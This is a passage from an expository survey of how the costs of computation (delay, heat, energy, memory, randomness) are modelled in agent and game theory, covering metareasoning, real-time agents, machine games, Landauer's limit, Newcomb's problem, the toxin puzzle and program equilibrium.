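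Suppose the first simulation succeeds. A second simulation would then succeed with probability 2/3 and raise B to 3/4, or fail and lower B to 1/2. The choice would be worth (2/3 × 3/4) + (1/3 × 1/2) = 2/3, which is what B is already worth. The second simulation gains nothing because neither result would give the agent a reason to switch to A. If the first simulation fails, a second also gains nothing, since a success would only bring B level with A. In both cases the agent should stop simulating and act.

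An agent that looks only one step ahead can stop too early when delay reduces utility only slightly. If each simulation reduces utility by 0.01 through delay, the second simulation still gains nothing by itself. But with probability 1/3 it leaves the two options level, and a third simulation would then gain 0.05. The expected net gain from continuing is ⅓ × (0.05 − 0.01) − 0.01, or about 0.003, so the agent should continue. Russell and Wefald used a one-step approximation anyway, because an agent can't usually evaluate every sequence of computations it might perform.

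Hay and colleagues define the exact problem by treating the deliberation as a decision process of its own. Its states are the results of the computations so far, and its actions are the available computations plus "stop". Each computation earns −*c*, and stopping earns the expected utility of the option that looks best. A rule for choosing computations is therefore worth

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-cN + \max_i \mu_i(S_N)\right]$$

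where *N* is the number of computations the agent performs and μ<sub>*i*</sub>(*S*<sub>*N*</sub>) is the expected utility of option *i* when it stops. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives a similar definition with the agent's beliefs as the states. Researchers call this a metalevel decision process, and reasoning about which computations to perform is metareasoning.

Hay and colleagues prove that the one-step rule never computes when the optimal rule would stop, so its only mistake is to stop too early. They also prove that the optimal rule runs at most λ(1 − λ)/*c* − 3 simulations in the example above, where λ is A's success rate and *c* is the cost of each simulation. The maximum is 2 simulations when *c* is 0.05 and 22 when *c* is 0.01. Some other problems have no maximum. If B's rate is either 1/3 or 2/3, successes and failures can keep cancelling each other out. When *c* is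 small enough, an optimal agent may then run any number of simulations, though the probability falls rapidly as the number grows, and their total cost can exceed the value of the decision.

Computations are actions in this model, but they aren't part of the output channel, since the environment never receives them. They only change what the agent knows and incur the cost *c*.

### The regress of metareasoning

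Choosing which computation to run also takes time, which *c* doesn't include. Finding the best sequence of computations is often harder than the original decision. The agent could work out how long to spend on finding it, but that would take time too, and so on without end. Thorstad reviews two kinds of reply to this regress in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*. One weakens the standards of rationality, and the other judges behaviour by the deliberation that produced it.

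Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by maximizing over programs. A program can reason about its own reasoning to any depth, but all this reasoning takes steps on *M* and delays the program's actions. *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*) therefore already accounts for the delay from every level of reasoning. If a program with a fixed habit scores better than one that carefully plans its own reasoning, the first program is the better design, and the agent doesn't have to work out why.

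This is a good account of what the best program is, but it leaves out who finds that program and how long the search takes. For the mail sorter, the designers found the sequence before the first letter arrived, and the model doesn't include their work. The paper also proves that an agent built from learned rules comes close to the best program if the rules and the estimates of their quality are accurate enough, but there too the learning happens outside the agent. If an agent had to redesign itself while running, the search would delay its actions, as any other computation would.

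### Measuring the cost of delay

*Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference* (Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that learn from rewards in an environment that keeps changing while they compute. Whenever the agent has no action ready, the environment applies a default behaviour, such as standing still. Regret is the reward an agent loses compared with the best policy acting at every step of the environment. The paper divides it into three parts, which come from having to learn, from inaction while the default is in control, and from acting on outdated observations.

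In the worst case, regret from inaction over τ seconds grows in proportion to

$$\frac{\tau}{\bar{\tau}_I} \times \frac{\bar{\tau}_I - \bar{\tau}_M}{\bar{\tau}_M}$$

where τ<sub>*M*</sub> is the average time the environment takes for one step and τ<sub>*I*</sub> is the average time between the agent's actions. The left-hand fraction counts the agent's actions, and the right-hand one counts the steps it misses between them. A Game Boy shows about 60 frames a second. If a network takes ten frames to compute an action and only then starts on the next, the default controls nine frames out of ten, and no amount of learning changes that.

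Riemer and colleagues run several copies of the network and stagger them so that a new action is ready at every frame. Ten copies would be enough to eliminate inaction in this example, but each action would still respond to an image ten frames old. Their worst-case bound on the regret from this delay grows with 1 − *p*<sup>*n*</sup>, where *n* is the number of frames that pass and *p* is the probability of the most likely next state in the least predictable situation. Over ten frames, this quantity is about 0.10 if *p* is 0.99 and 0.65 if *p* is 0.9.

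They tested the method on Pokémon Blue, Tetris and three Atari games, with networks of up to about a billion parameters. In Tetris, networks of a million parameters or more did no better than random play when they ran as a single process. With staggered processes, they earned much more reward, even at around a billion parameters. The staggered agents also progressed faster in Pokémon Blue. In the Atari game Krull, which is fairly predictable, they surpassed human performance despite long delays. In Boxing, where the opponent behaves unpredictably, larger networks struggled to stay at human level.

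The number of copies needed grew roughly in proportion to the time a network took to compute an action. Each copy had its own processor core, and the regret calculation doesn't include the electricity those cores used.

The problem is worse for language models, because they can write thousands of words of reasoning before they act. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested them on three games: crossing a busy road, playing Snake, and cooking with a partner. Each game moves forward whenever the model has generated a fixed number of tokens, which are small pieces of text. If the model has no action ready, the game uses a default.

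One study compared a planning agent, which reasons for as long as it needs, with a reactive agent, which must answer within each step. A third agent, AgileThinker, runs a planner and a reactive model in parallel and lets the reactive model read the planner's unfinished reasoning. Each agent played 32 times in every setting, with scores between 0 and 1. When the allowance dropped from 32,000 tokens per step to 4,000, the planning agent's average score fell from 0.92 to 0.05, while AgileThinker's fell from 0.90 to 0.58. The reactive agent coped with time pressure, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became harder, while AgileThinker's fell from 0.88 to 0.50. In one game of Snake, the planning agent hit a wall because the snake kept moving while the agent was reasoning.

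AgileThinker's designers decide in advance how to share the time between planning and reacting. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to decide for itself how long to reason. Their environment applies a null action whenever the model is late, the same device that Russell and Subramanian had used. They started with a model trained on games that wait for the player and then added three changes to its training, one at a time. The rewards on Snake tasks of the kind used in training were:

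| Training | 200 tokens per step | 100 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The game waits for the model | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| The game no longer waits | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| The model also sees new positions while reasoning | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Time pressure also increases gradually | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

The largest improvement at 50 tokens came from training in a game that keeps running while the agent computes. Gradually increasing the pressure also helped a good deal on these tasks, but on a Snake task left out of training it raised the reward at 50 tokens only from 0.57 to 0.60.

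In these experiments, AgileThinker averaged only 18 percent of the available reward on tasks left out of training. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because Wen and colleagues used the much larger DeepSeek models and allowed thousands of tokens per step, while Schneider and colleagues allowed 50 to 400.

Counting tokens makes such experiments repeatable on any hardware. Wen and colleagues found that AgileThinker kept its advantage when they measured real time instead. In both sets of games, the score depends on which actions the model sends and when. Two models that send the same actions at the same token counts get the same score, even if one uses a hundred times as much electricity.

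### Why a clock is not enough for heat

The output channel can represent delay because the environment receives the agent's silence as a null action. It can't represent heat, as the comparison of the busy program with the idle one on a timer showed in the Heating Up game.

An opponent can partly inspect a player's reasoning by noticing how long she takes to reply, and a channel with time stamps includes that information. An opponent who can read her memory may learn things that the timing doesn't reveal.

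Bounded optimality solves one problem raised by heat. It maximizes over the programs in *L*<sub>*M*</sub>, so it can't recommend a pair such as (X, cool) that none of them produces. But once heat counts, a program's value depends directly on *l* and *M*, not only on Agent(*l*, *M*), so the separation is lost again.

Even when actions are time-stamped, the output channel captures only the delay to the agent's own actions. Suppose two trading programs share a processor, and one computes so heavily between its orders that the other's orders go out late. A lighter program could send the same orders at the same times without delaying the other program. The heavier and lighter programs would then have different effects on the market, even though their time-stamped actions were identical.

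## Energy, memory and randomness as costs in the payoff

A time-stamped output channel records an agent's delays but not the electricity, memory or random numbers it uses. A modeller can leave the channel unchanged, so that the environment still receives only actions, and make the payoff depend on both the actions and the measured use of these resources. Much of the work on this approach comes from game theory, the study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what several people choose.

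### Machine games

*Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) starts with a game in which a player sees a large odd number and can either say whether it is prime or decline to answer. A right answer earns $2, a wrong one loses $1,000, and declining earns $1. Standard game theory ignores the effort of calculation, so the optimal choice is to work out the answer however long the number is. Most people would take the dollar if the number had enough digits.

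In their model, which they had set out earlier in *Game Theory with Costly Computation* (2008), each player chooses a Turing machine instead of a strategy. The machine reads the player's private information, called her type, along with a supply of random bits, and its output is her action. A complexity function assigns a number to each run of the machine. The number can stand for running time, memory, the length of the program, or some combination of these. Player *i*'s utility is

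$$u_i(\vec{t}, \vec{a}, \vec{c})$$

where the three lists contain the types, the actions and the complexities. The first list also includes a type for "nature", which covers facts that no player chooses. The third covers every player's machine, so the model can represent someone who only wants her machine to finish before her rival's.

Two machines that send the same action can therefore earn different payoffs, which is impossible under Legg and Hutter's measure. As with bounded optimality, any action that is optimal in the model can be produced by some machine at the cost the model assigns to it.

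For the guessing game, Halpern and Pass use random odd numbers between 2<sup>100</sup> and 2<sup>101</sup>. Giving a fixed answer takes 1 unit of time. Runs of less than 2 units leave the payoff unchanged, and longer runs reduce it by 2. Testing whether any of these numbers is prime takes more than 2 units, so a program that runs the test and answers correctly earns 2 − 2 = 0. About one odd number in 35 of this size is prime, so a program that always answers "composite" loses about 27 on average. Declining to answer earns 1 and is the best choice.

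For any particular prime, though, a program that prints "prime" without examining the number takes 1 unit of time and earns 2. The player can't pick that program unless she already knows the number is prime. Halpern and Pass therefore score a program by its average payoff over all the numbers she might receive. When computation doesn't affect the payoff, a strategy that is best on average is also best for each number, but here it isn't.

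They leave the work of finding the best machine out of the payoff, and assume that players already know every machine's cost, perhaps from experience. Russell and Subramanian's account of the best program also leaves out the work of finding it.

### A charge for randomness

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, scored 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with probability 1/3.

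In their version of rock-paper-scissors, Halpern and Pass subtract 1 from a player's payoff if her program always plays the same move and 2 if it uses randomness. Suppose Ann's opponent plays all three moves with equal probability. Ann then averages 0 before the subtraction whatever she does, so a fixed move leaves her with −1 and a random one with −2. She should play a fixed move, say rock. But her opponent should then always play paper, and Ann should reply with scissors, and so on.

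The game now has no equilibrium. Before costs, the payoff of a random choice is an average of the payoffs of the moves it mixes, so at least one of those moves does at least as well when played on its own, and it avoids the extra cost of randomizing. So no player randomizes in equilibrium. But if both players use fixed moves, at least one of them can do better by switching. The argument holds for any extra cost on randomness, however small.

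Equilibrium can also disappear when only long calculations have a cost. Suppose the first 10,000 steps are free and the only source of randomness is a fair coin. In rock-paper-scissors, each player must choose each move with probability 1/3 in equilibrium, but a program that tosses the coin at most *T* times can produce only multiples of 1/2<sup>*T*</sup>, which never equal 1/3. A player could get exactly 1/3 by tossing twice, playing rock on two heads, paper on heads then tails, and scissors on tails then heads, and starting again on two tails. However, a long run of tails could exceed any time limit. If she gives up after 10,000 tosses and plays rock, her opponent can gain almost nothing by exploiting the difference, so the players can still reach an approximate equilibrium. *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games* (2014) notes that an exact equilibrium always exists if randomness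 is free and all the probabilities in the game are computable.

The freedom to choose the charges is also a weakness. A modeller can make any computable strategies an equilibrium by charging enough for everything else, as Halpern and Pass acknowledge. They reply that people do stick with strategies they know are not the best, because switching is a burden. That is true, but it doesn't determine how large the charge should be. Unless the modeller has independent evidence for the charges, she can explain any behaviour after the fact.

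### Memory in the prisoner's dilemma

Small changes in what a modeller penalises can reverse the result. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Rubinstein, 1986), players choose machines to play this game infinitely many times. In each round, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets −1.

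The machines are finite automata, which have a fixed number of internal states and move between them according to what the other player does. In every round, the model deducts a tiny amount from a player's payoff for each state, whether or not her machine ever uses it. The deduction is so small that she considers it only when choosing between machines that otherwise give the same average payoff.

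The strategy tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. It needs two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting. When two tit-for-tat machines meet, they always cooperate and never enter the defecting state, so either player can save a fee by removing it. That player's machine then always cooperates, and the other player can earn 3 in every round by always defecting.

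So tit for tat is not an equilibrium. Rubinstein's own solution concept also requires each machine to remain the best choice at every stage of play, and he proves that this excludes full cooperation. The players' combined payoff averages at most 2 per round, which they could get by taking turns defecting. They would get 4 per round by cooperating.

Halpern and Pass find that cooperation can be an equilibrium when using memory lowers a player's payoff. They consider a prisoner's dilemma repeated for a fixed number of rounds, in which mutual cooperation earns each player 3 and defecting against a cooperator earns 5. Without the memory penalty, both players should defect in the last round, hence also in the round before, and so on back to the first. A program can beat tit for tat by cooperating until the last round and then defecting, but it needs memory to count the rounds. If each round matters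 10 percent less than the one before, defecting at the end of a 50-round game adds only 2 × 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.01. If the penalty for the memory is larger than that, tit for tat is an equilibrium.

The games differ in length and in how they weight later rounds, so this isn't a controlled comparison. But the penalties also apply to different things, counting towards the last round in Halpern and Pass's game and keeping a threat that nobody carries out in Rubinstein's. Knowing that using memory lowers the payoff is not enough to predict whether the players will cooperate.

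### The physical minimum

Physics sets a lower limit on one of these costs. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *T* is the absolute temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules per kelvin. At 300 kelvin, a warm room, the limit is

$$1.38 \times 10^{-23} \times 300 \times 0.693 \approx 2.9 \times 10^{-21} \text{ joules}$$

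Ordinary processors discard bits all the time. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) gives the example of an AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. An output of 0 could have come from any of the other three input pairs. Most physicists accept Landauer's principle, although *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) lists objections to it.

Real computers use far more energy than this. The figures in the middle column come from *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), and the last column divides them by Landauer's limit for one bit.

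| Operation | Energy in joules | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Switching one logic gate | 10<sup>−16</sup> to 10<sup>−13</sup> | 35,000 to 35 million |
| Sending one bit across a chip | 6 × 10<sup>−13</sup> | about 200 million |
| Accessing one bit in main memory | about 5 × 10<sup>−12</sup> | about 1.7 billion |

Most of the energy a chip uses has nothing to do with erasing information. A chip stores and sends bits as electric charge, and it has to charge and discharge whole wires to move them. Erasing faster also takes more energy, and even an ideal device can reach Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, only if it erases infinitely slowly. Slowing down is not enough for ordinary hardware. *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells* (2025) measured the cells in a computer's main memory and found that they stayed above the limit even with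 effectively unlimited time, because they were already out of thermal equilibrium when each erasure began.

The minimum energy a program must use under Landauer's limit depends on how many bits it erases, and programs with the same policy can erase very different numbers of bits. On present hardware, the number of bits erased would still be a poor guide to actual energy use, because moving data uses so much energy. A modeller who wants a realistic energy term in the payoff has to measure the energy used by a particular program on a particular machine.

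### The free-energy rule

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, derive a penalty from the decision itself. They begin with a single gas molecule in a box. Pushing it into a fraction *p* of the box at constant temperature takes −*kT* ln *p* of work. For half the box, the work is *kT* ln 2, which equals Landauer's limit for one bit.

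They treat deliberation as a similar narrowing of possibilities. Before deliberating, the agent would choose each action *x* with some habitual probability *p*<sub>0</sub>(*x*). Deliberating changes this to *p*(*x*). Ortega and Braun assume that the cost of a change depends only on probabilities, that the costs of successive changes add up, and that reaching a less likely outcome costs more. The cost must then be logarithmic, and the agent should choose *p* to maximize

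$$\sum_x p(x)U(x) - \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)}$$

The left-hand sum is expected utility. The right-hand term is the information cost, which grows as the agent moves further from its habit. A larger β reduces this cost. Physicists call a quantity of this form a free energy. To choose optimally, the agent multiplies each habitual probability by *e*<sup>β*U*(*x*)</sup> and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

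In the heater example, the best total over two steps is 1.8 if the agent sends "heat" first and 0.8 if it sends "off" first. Suppose its habit is to choose each half the time and β is 1. Multiplying these equal probabilities by *e*<sup>1.8</sup> and *e*<sup>0.8</sup> makes "heat" 2.72 times as likely as "off", so the agent sends "heat" first 73 percent of the time.

| First action | Expected reward | Information cost | Net value |
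|---|---|---|---|
| "Heat" half the time | 1.30 | 0 | 1.30 |
| "Heat" 73 percent of the time | 1.53 | 0.11 | 1.42 |
| Always "heat" | 1.80 | 0.69 | 1.11 |

With these numbers, certainty isn't worth its cost. As β increases, the agent approaches "always heat", and as β falls to zero, it returns to its habit. An agent with a better habit incurs a smaller cost. If it already chose "heat" 90 percent of the time, the rule would raise this to 96 percent at a cost of only 0.03.

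*The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) calls agents "bounded-optimal" if they make the best possible trade-off between utility and processing cost. Its definition differs from Russell and Subramanian's because it includes neither a program nor a machine.

Because of that omission, the heater's single-comparison program and its elaborate simulation have the same information cost if they start from the same habit and end with the same probabilities, even though the simulation uses far more electricity. The rule therefore works best where nobody can inspect the computation. One of Ortega and Braun's examples is an antelope choosing which way to run from a predator.

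### Work capacity

In principle, an agent can also gain energy by processing information, and *Information Thermodynamics of Agents* (Fiderer, Barth et al., 2025) calculates how much. Each percept reaches the agent as the state of a small physical system, such as a particle in one of two positions. The agent changes that state to encode its next action and passes the system back. If the agent can predict the particle's position, it can extract work by letting that position become random, much as expanding gas drives a piston.

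The average work per round is at most

$$W = \langle H(A_t \mid M_t) - H(S_t \mid M_t) \rangle$$

in units of *kT* ln 2. *A*<sub>*t*</sub> is the action, *S*<sub>*t*</sub> the percept that follows, and *M*<sub>*t*</sub> the agent's memory. *H* measures uncertainty in bits, here the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows what is in the memory. The angle brackets denote a long-run average. The work capacity of an environment is the highest value of *W* that agents with finite memories can reach or approach.

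Fiderer and colleagues' first main result covers environments without feedback, where actions do not influence later percepts. For any given memory size, the most efficient agents are those that predict percepts as well as that memory allows and choose their actions completely at random, without remembering them. Suppose 0 always follows 1, while 0 and 1 are equally likely to follow 0. Two thirds of the percepts are therefore 0. An agent that remembers the last percept has one bit of uncertainty about the next one two thirds of the time and none otherwise, so it can extract 1 − 2/3 = 1/3 of a unit per round. An agent without memory can extract only 0.08.

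With feedback, good prediction can prevent an agent from extracting any work. Fiderer and colleagues prove that in some environments the sets of best predictors, agents with the most random actions, and most efficient agents have no members in common. In their example, action 0 always produces percept 0, while action 1 produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. To predict as well as possible, the agent has to remember which action it has just sent. But then *H*(*A*<sub>*t*</sub> | *M*<sub>*t*</sub>) is zero, so *W* can't be positive. An agent that chooses its action by tossing a fair coin and then forgets the result achieves a *W* of 0.19. The most efficient agent chooses action 0 about 71 percent of the time, also forgets its choice, and achieves 0.27.

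Now suppose another agent chooses action 0 with the same 71 percent probability but keeps a record of each action until the percept arrives. The two agents have the same policy and can't be distinguished by their interaction with the environment. By the formula, however, the second agent has to use 0.29 units per round while the first gains 0.27. The difference comes entirely from what they store.

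These amounts are tiny. At room temperature, 0.27 units is about 8 × 10<sup>−22</sup> joules, and accessing one bit in main memory takes more than six billion times as much energy. The theory assumes ideal equipment, and its most efficient agents have no goal besides extracting work. It shows that energy use can depend on memory even when behaviour doesn't, but it is not yet much help in designing an efficient computer.

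### When one price is enough

The simplest way to account for computation in the payoff is to subtract a fixed amount for each unit of the resource used. This works for the solar-panel controller mentioned earlier if the grid pays the same rate for every unit of electricity the controller could have exported. Each unit it uses then reduces income by the same amount, whatever the controller does and whatever the weather, and has no other effect on its task.

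The modeller still has to choose a unit of complexity. If a program uses both energy and memory, a single complexity number fixes an exchange rate between them. Halpern and Pass note that a list of numbers may sometimes be more appropriate.

A fixed penalty fails when the harm depends on the state of the world. Suppose the thermometer in the Heating Up game is on 95 percent of the time, and a lamp shows the agent whether it is on. As before, X is worth 10 but finding it heats the computer, while P is worth 1 and needs no heat. The best program computes X only when the lamp shows that the thermometer is off, and otherwise sends P. It earns 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.45 on average.

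A fixed penalty for heat cannot produce this program. Heating the computer and sending X loses 9.5 on average, so a modeller might set the penalty at 9.5. X then appears to be worth 0.5, and the agent always sends P, for a payoff of 1. If she sets the penalty below 9, X appears to be worth more than P, and the agent computes X even when the lamp shows that the thermometer is on. Its average payoff is then only 0.5.

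Machine games can handle this case. The thermometer's setting becomes part of nature's type, the lamp becomes part of the player's type, and complexity stands for heat. Utility depends on all of these and on the action, so the modeller can set it to 0 exactly when the thermometer is on and the computer is hot. Halpern and Pass also allow complexity to depend on nature's type, so the modeller can include her uncertainty about how hot a given computer will get.

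The amount a unit of energy subtracts from the payoff can also depend on how much energy the agent has left. The textbook chapter *Embodied Cognitive Science* describes the Fungus Eater, an imaginary robot that the psychologist Masanao Toda proposed in 1961. It collects uranium ore on a distant planet and runs on a fungus that grows there. Everything it does uses energy, including thinking, and it dies if its store runs out. If it needs 4 units of fungus to reach the next patch, using 2 to plan a route hardly matters when it has 50, but when it has 5, planning would leave it with 3 and it would die on the way. A payoff that subtracted the same average amount for every unit would make the robot think too little when its store is full and too much when its store is nearly empty.

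To get this right, the modeller has to track the store from step to step, so that thinking changes the state of the world as well as the score. The same applies to the heater when its computer warms the room by 1.5 degrees per step. Sending "heat" and then "off" overheats the room and scores 0, while sending "off" twice takes it to 18.5 and then 19 degrees and scores 1. If the modeller leaves out the warming and instead subtracts a fixed amount per step for computing, every sequence's score falls equally, so "heat" and then "off" still scores highest in her model, however large that amount is.

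In the basic machine game each machine runs in isolation, so its output can't depend on what the other machines consume. When players exchange messages during play, they can react to the messages but not to each other's computing. For the two trading programs that share a processor, the modeller can reduce the second trader's payoff when the first program computes heavily, but the second program can't detect that its orders are late and change them. It could do so only if the first program's computing affected what the second program receives.

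## Payoffs that depend on how an agent decides

In the basic machine game, nobody can observe a machine while it runs, but in many real situations others can learn something about how an agent decides. A rival may read a program's code, a colleague may notice that someone is about to change her plans, and a good judge of character may predict a person's choice. The way an agent decides can then affect its payoff before it sends any action.

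If the observer responds only to what the agent will do or would do, the payoff depends on the agent's policy. The modeller can then give the environment the whole policy in advance, instead of one action at a time, and still keep the agent's program outside the environment. This does not work if the observer responds to something that can differ between two programs with the same policy.

### A prediction of the action

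Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, involves two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only B. In the version used in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), a predictor has already put the million in B if she predicted that the agent would take only B, and has otherwise left it empty. Her past predictions have been right 99 percent of the time.

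If the predictor is equally accurate about everyone, agents who take only B average $990,000 and agents who take both average $11,000. But the predictor has already left, and whatever is in B, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more. Causal decision theory, which compares actions by what they cause, therefore recommends taking both. Evidential decision theory, which picks the action that would be the best news, recommends taking only B, as does Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory. An agent that follows functional decision theory chooses the output of its own decision procedure that would lead to the best result, taking into account that the predictor has a model of that procedure.

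A Legg–Hutter environment produces each percept from the history so far, so it can't fill box B in response to an action the agent hasn't sent yet. If the environment receives the agent's policy, it can look up the agent's choice, fill box B accordingly, and make a random mistake 1 percent of the time. Two programs with the same policy then have the same expected payoff.

This works only if the predictor's mistakes don't depend on the program. Suppose two programs each have a week to answer, and both take only B. One decides immediately and waits, while the other calculates all week. A predictor with an hour to simulate them will be right about the first but has to guess about the second. If she guesses by tossing a coin, the first program gets $1,000,000 and the second averages $500,000, although they send the same action at the same moment.

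### A prize for an intention

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a prize awarded for an intention alone. A billionaire offers a woman a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner that she trusts completely will check for the intention. If the scanner detects it, the money will be in her account by ten in the morning, and she can keep it whether or not she drinks.

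She can't get the money by planning to collect it and then change her mind, because if that is her plan at midnight, she doesn't intend to drink. She might instead decide to go through with it, because a million dollars is worth a day of illness. But by the afternoon the money will either be in her account or not, and drinking won't change that, so she'll have no reason to drink and a good reason not to. Because she can foresee this at midnight, she can't form the intention.

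The contract forbids her from giving herself another reason to drink, such as by promising someone she will, signing away her savings to a political party she dislikes if she doesn't, or hiring a hitman to enforce the plan. It also rules out hypnosis and deliberate forgetting. She finds no evidence, of the kind available in Newcomb's problem, that earlier recipients won only when they drank, because nobody has received the offer before.

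In Kavka's toxin puzzle, a person is paid a million dollars if at midnight she intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon that would make her ill for a day, whether or not she then drinks it. Kavka argues that an intention is a disposition to act, based on reasons for acting. The money gives her a reason to intend to drink but no reason to drink, so in his view she can't form the intention just by commanding herself to drink. He thinks people can't intend whatever they like, just as they can't believe whatever they like.

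Two people who both leave the toxin alone can receive different payoffs. The first hasn't thought ahead. At midnight she sincerely intends to drink, but the next morning she finds the million dollars in her account, realises that she has no reason to drink, and pours the toxin away. The second foresees all this, never forms the intention, and gets no money. They have the same policy, since neither would drink whether or not the money had arrived.

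A modeller could add "intend to drink" to the list of actions. The agent would then choose it and collect the prize, and the puzzle would disappear. This change has the same fault as the pair (X, cool) in the Heating Up game, because the agent may have no way to produce that output.

### Programs that read each other

In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), players submit programs to a shared computer, and each program can read the others before it chooses an action. The idea comes from John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

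In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Two players who choose their actions directly would both defect and get 1 each.

Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the other player's program has the same text as its own, and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, they both cooperate and each gets a payoff of 3. A player who submits anything else gets at most 1, because the other player's program defects, so neither gains by switching. Tennenholtz calls such a set of programs a program equilibrium.

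The same method works in other games. Every player submits a program that plays an agreed strategy if all the programs' texts match. If one player's text differs, the other programs play whatever hurts that player most. Tennenholtz proves that this can sustain any combination of strategies that gives each player at least as much as she would get under that punishment.

In this game, even a program's complete policy does not determine its payoff. A program Q could contain a copy of the text of Tennenholtz's program, P, and cooperate exactly when its opponent's text matches that copy. P and Q then have the same policy, since both cooperate with P and defect against every other program. But P gets 3 against P, while Q gets 0, because Q cooperates and P defects against any program whose text differs from its own.

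Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, calls Tennenholtz's equilibrium fragile and unlikely to occur in practice. His alternative program cooperates with a small probability ε and otherwise does whatever the opponent does against it. When two copies meet, each has to work out what the other does, which depends on what the first does. At every level the program has a chance ε of cooperating outright, so the chain eventually ends in cooperation, which is copied back to the start. If ε is 0.05, the chain averages 20 levels. A program that always defects gets 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.20 against Oesterheld's program, compared with the 3 it could get by cooperating.

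*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) also achieves cooperation between programs with different texts, using proofs. Each program cooperates if it can prove that the other will. If there is a proof that both cooperate, each program finds it and cooperates. Löb's theorem, which produced the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem, implies that such a proof exists.

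Programs that simulate their opponent respond to its behaviour, so a harmless difference in its text need not matter. But *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* proves that, unless they share a source of random numbers, these programs can't sustain all the outcomes that Tennenholtz's programs can by reading the opponent's text. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* also accounts for the time simulations take by reducing the payoffs of programs that run for longer.

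### Players who may give themselves away

People may notice each other's plans, even though they can't read each other's source code. *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) gives the example of two firms deciding whether to sue each other. Suing earns a firm a small reward *r*, and being sued costs it a larger penalty *p*. Each board meets in private, but its decision leaks with probability ε, and a firm that learns it is about to be sued will sue as well. If ε*p* is greater than *r*, neither firm should sue. With a reward of 1 and a penalty of 10, this condition holds when the leak probability is above 10 percent.

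Standard game theory assumes that when a player considers switching strategies, the other players' strategies stay the same. Halpern and Pass drop this assumption. A player is rational in their model if, for every alternative strategy σ′,

$$u_i(\sigma_i, \mu_{-i}) \geq u_i(\sigma'_i, \mu'_{-i})$$

Here σ is the strategy she intends to play, μ is what she expects the others to do if she plays it, and μ′ is what she expects them to do if she switches to σ′. When μ′ always equals μ, this is the standard definition.

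In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose a player intends to cooperate and is sure that the other player will too. If she defects instead, the other player notices with probability α and also defects. Cooperating earns 3. Defecting earns 5 if the other player doesn't notice and 1 if he does, which averages 5(1 − α) + α = 5 − 4α. She therefore does better on average by cooperating when α is greater than 1/2.

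*Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2016) also covers the case where a player is unsure whether the other intends to cooperate. If the other player intends to cooperate with probability β, cooperating earns 3β on average and defecting earns 1 + 4β − 4αβ. Cooperating is at least as good when α, the chance of detection, is at least (1 + β)/(4β). If β is 1/2, α must be at least 3/4. If β is below 1/3, defecting earns more even when detection is certain.

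Capraro and Halpern want to explain why people cooperate in anonymous experiments, where they play over computers and nobody can see them hesitate. They suggest that people bring their beliefs from everyday life into the laboratory, and they cite evidence that liars overestimate how easily others detect their lies. In such an experiment, the payoff depends only on the actions and the player is wrong about being visible, whereas the leak in the boardroom example is real.

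Halpern and Pass kept the original game and put the possibility of a leak into the players' beliefs. They had considered adding a stage in which plans leak and players respond, which would treat a real leak as another output. But the responses could leak too, as could the responses to those, so a strategy would have to cover an unlimited series of leaks. The modeller would also need a probability for every leak, and it would be unclear what "intending" an action means for a player who may revise it after each leak.

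### Fair and unfair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in that problem. Behaviour here includes what the agent would do, so in a fair problem a predictor can reward or punish the agent for an action she expects it to take, but not for the algorithm that produces the action.

| Case | What the payoff depends on | Fair? |
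|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | The action and a prediction of it | Yes, if all programs are equally easy to predict |
| Toxin puzzle | An intention at midnight | No |
| Tennenholtz's program | Whether the texts match | No |
| Oesterheld's program | What the opponent does against it | Yes |
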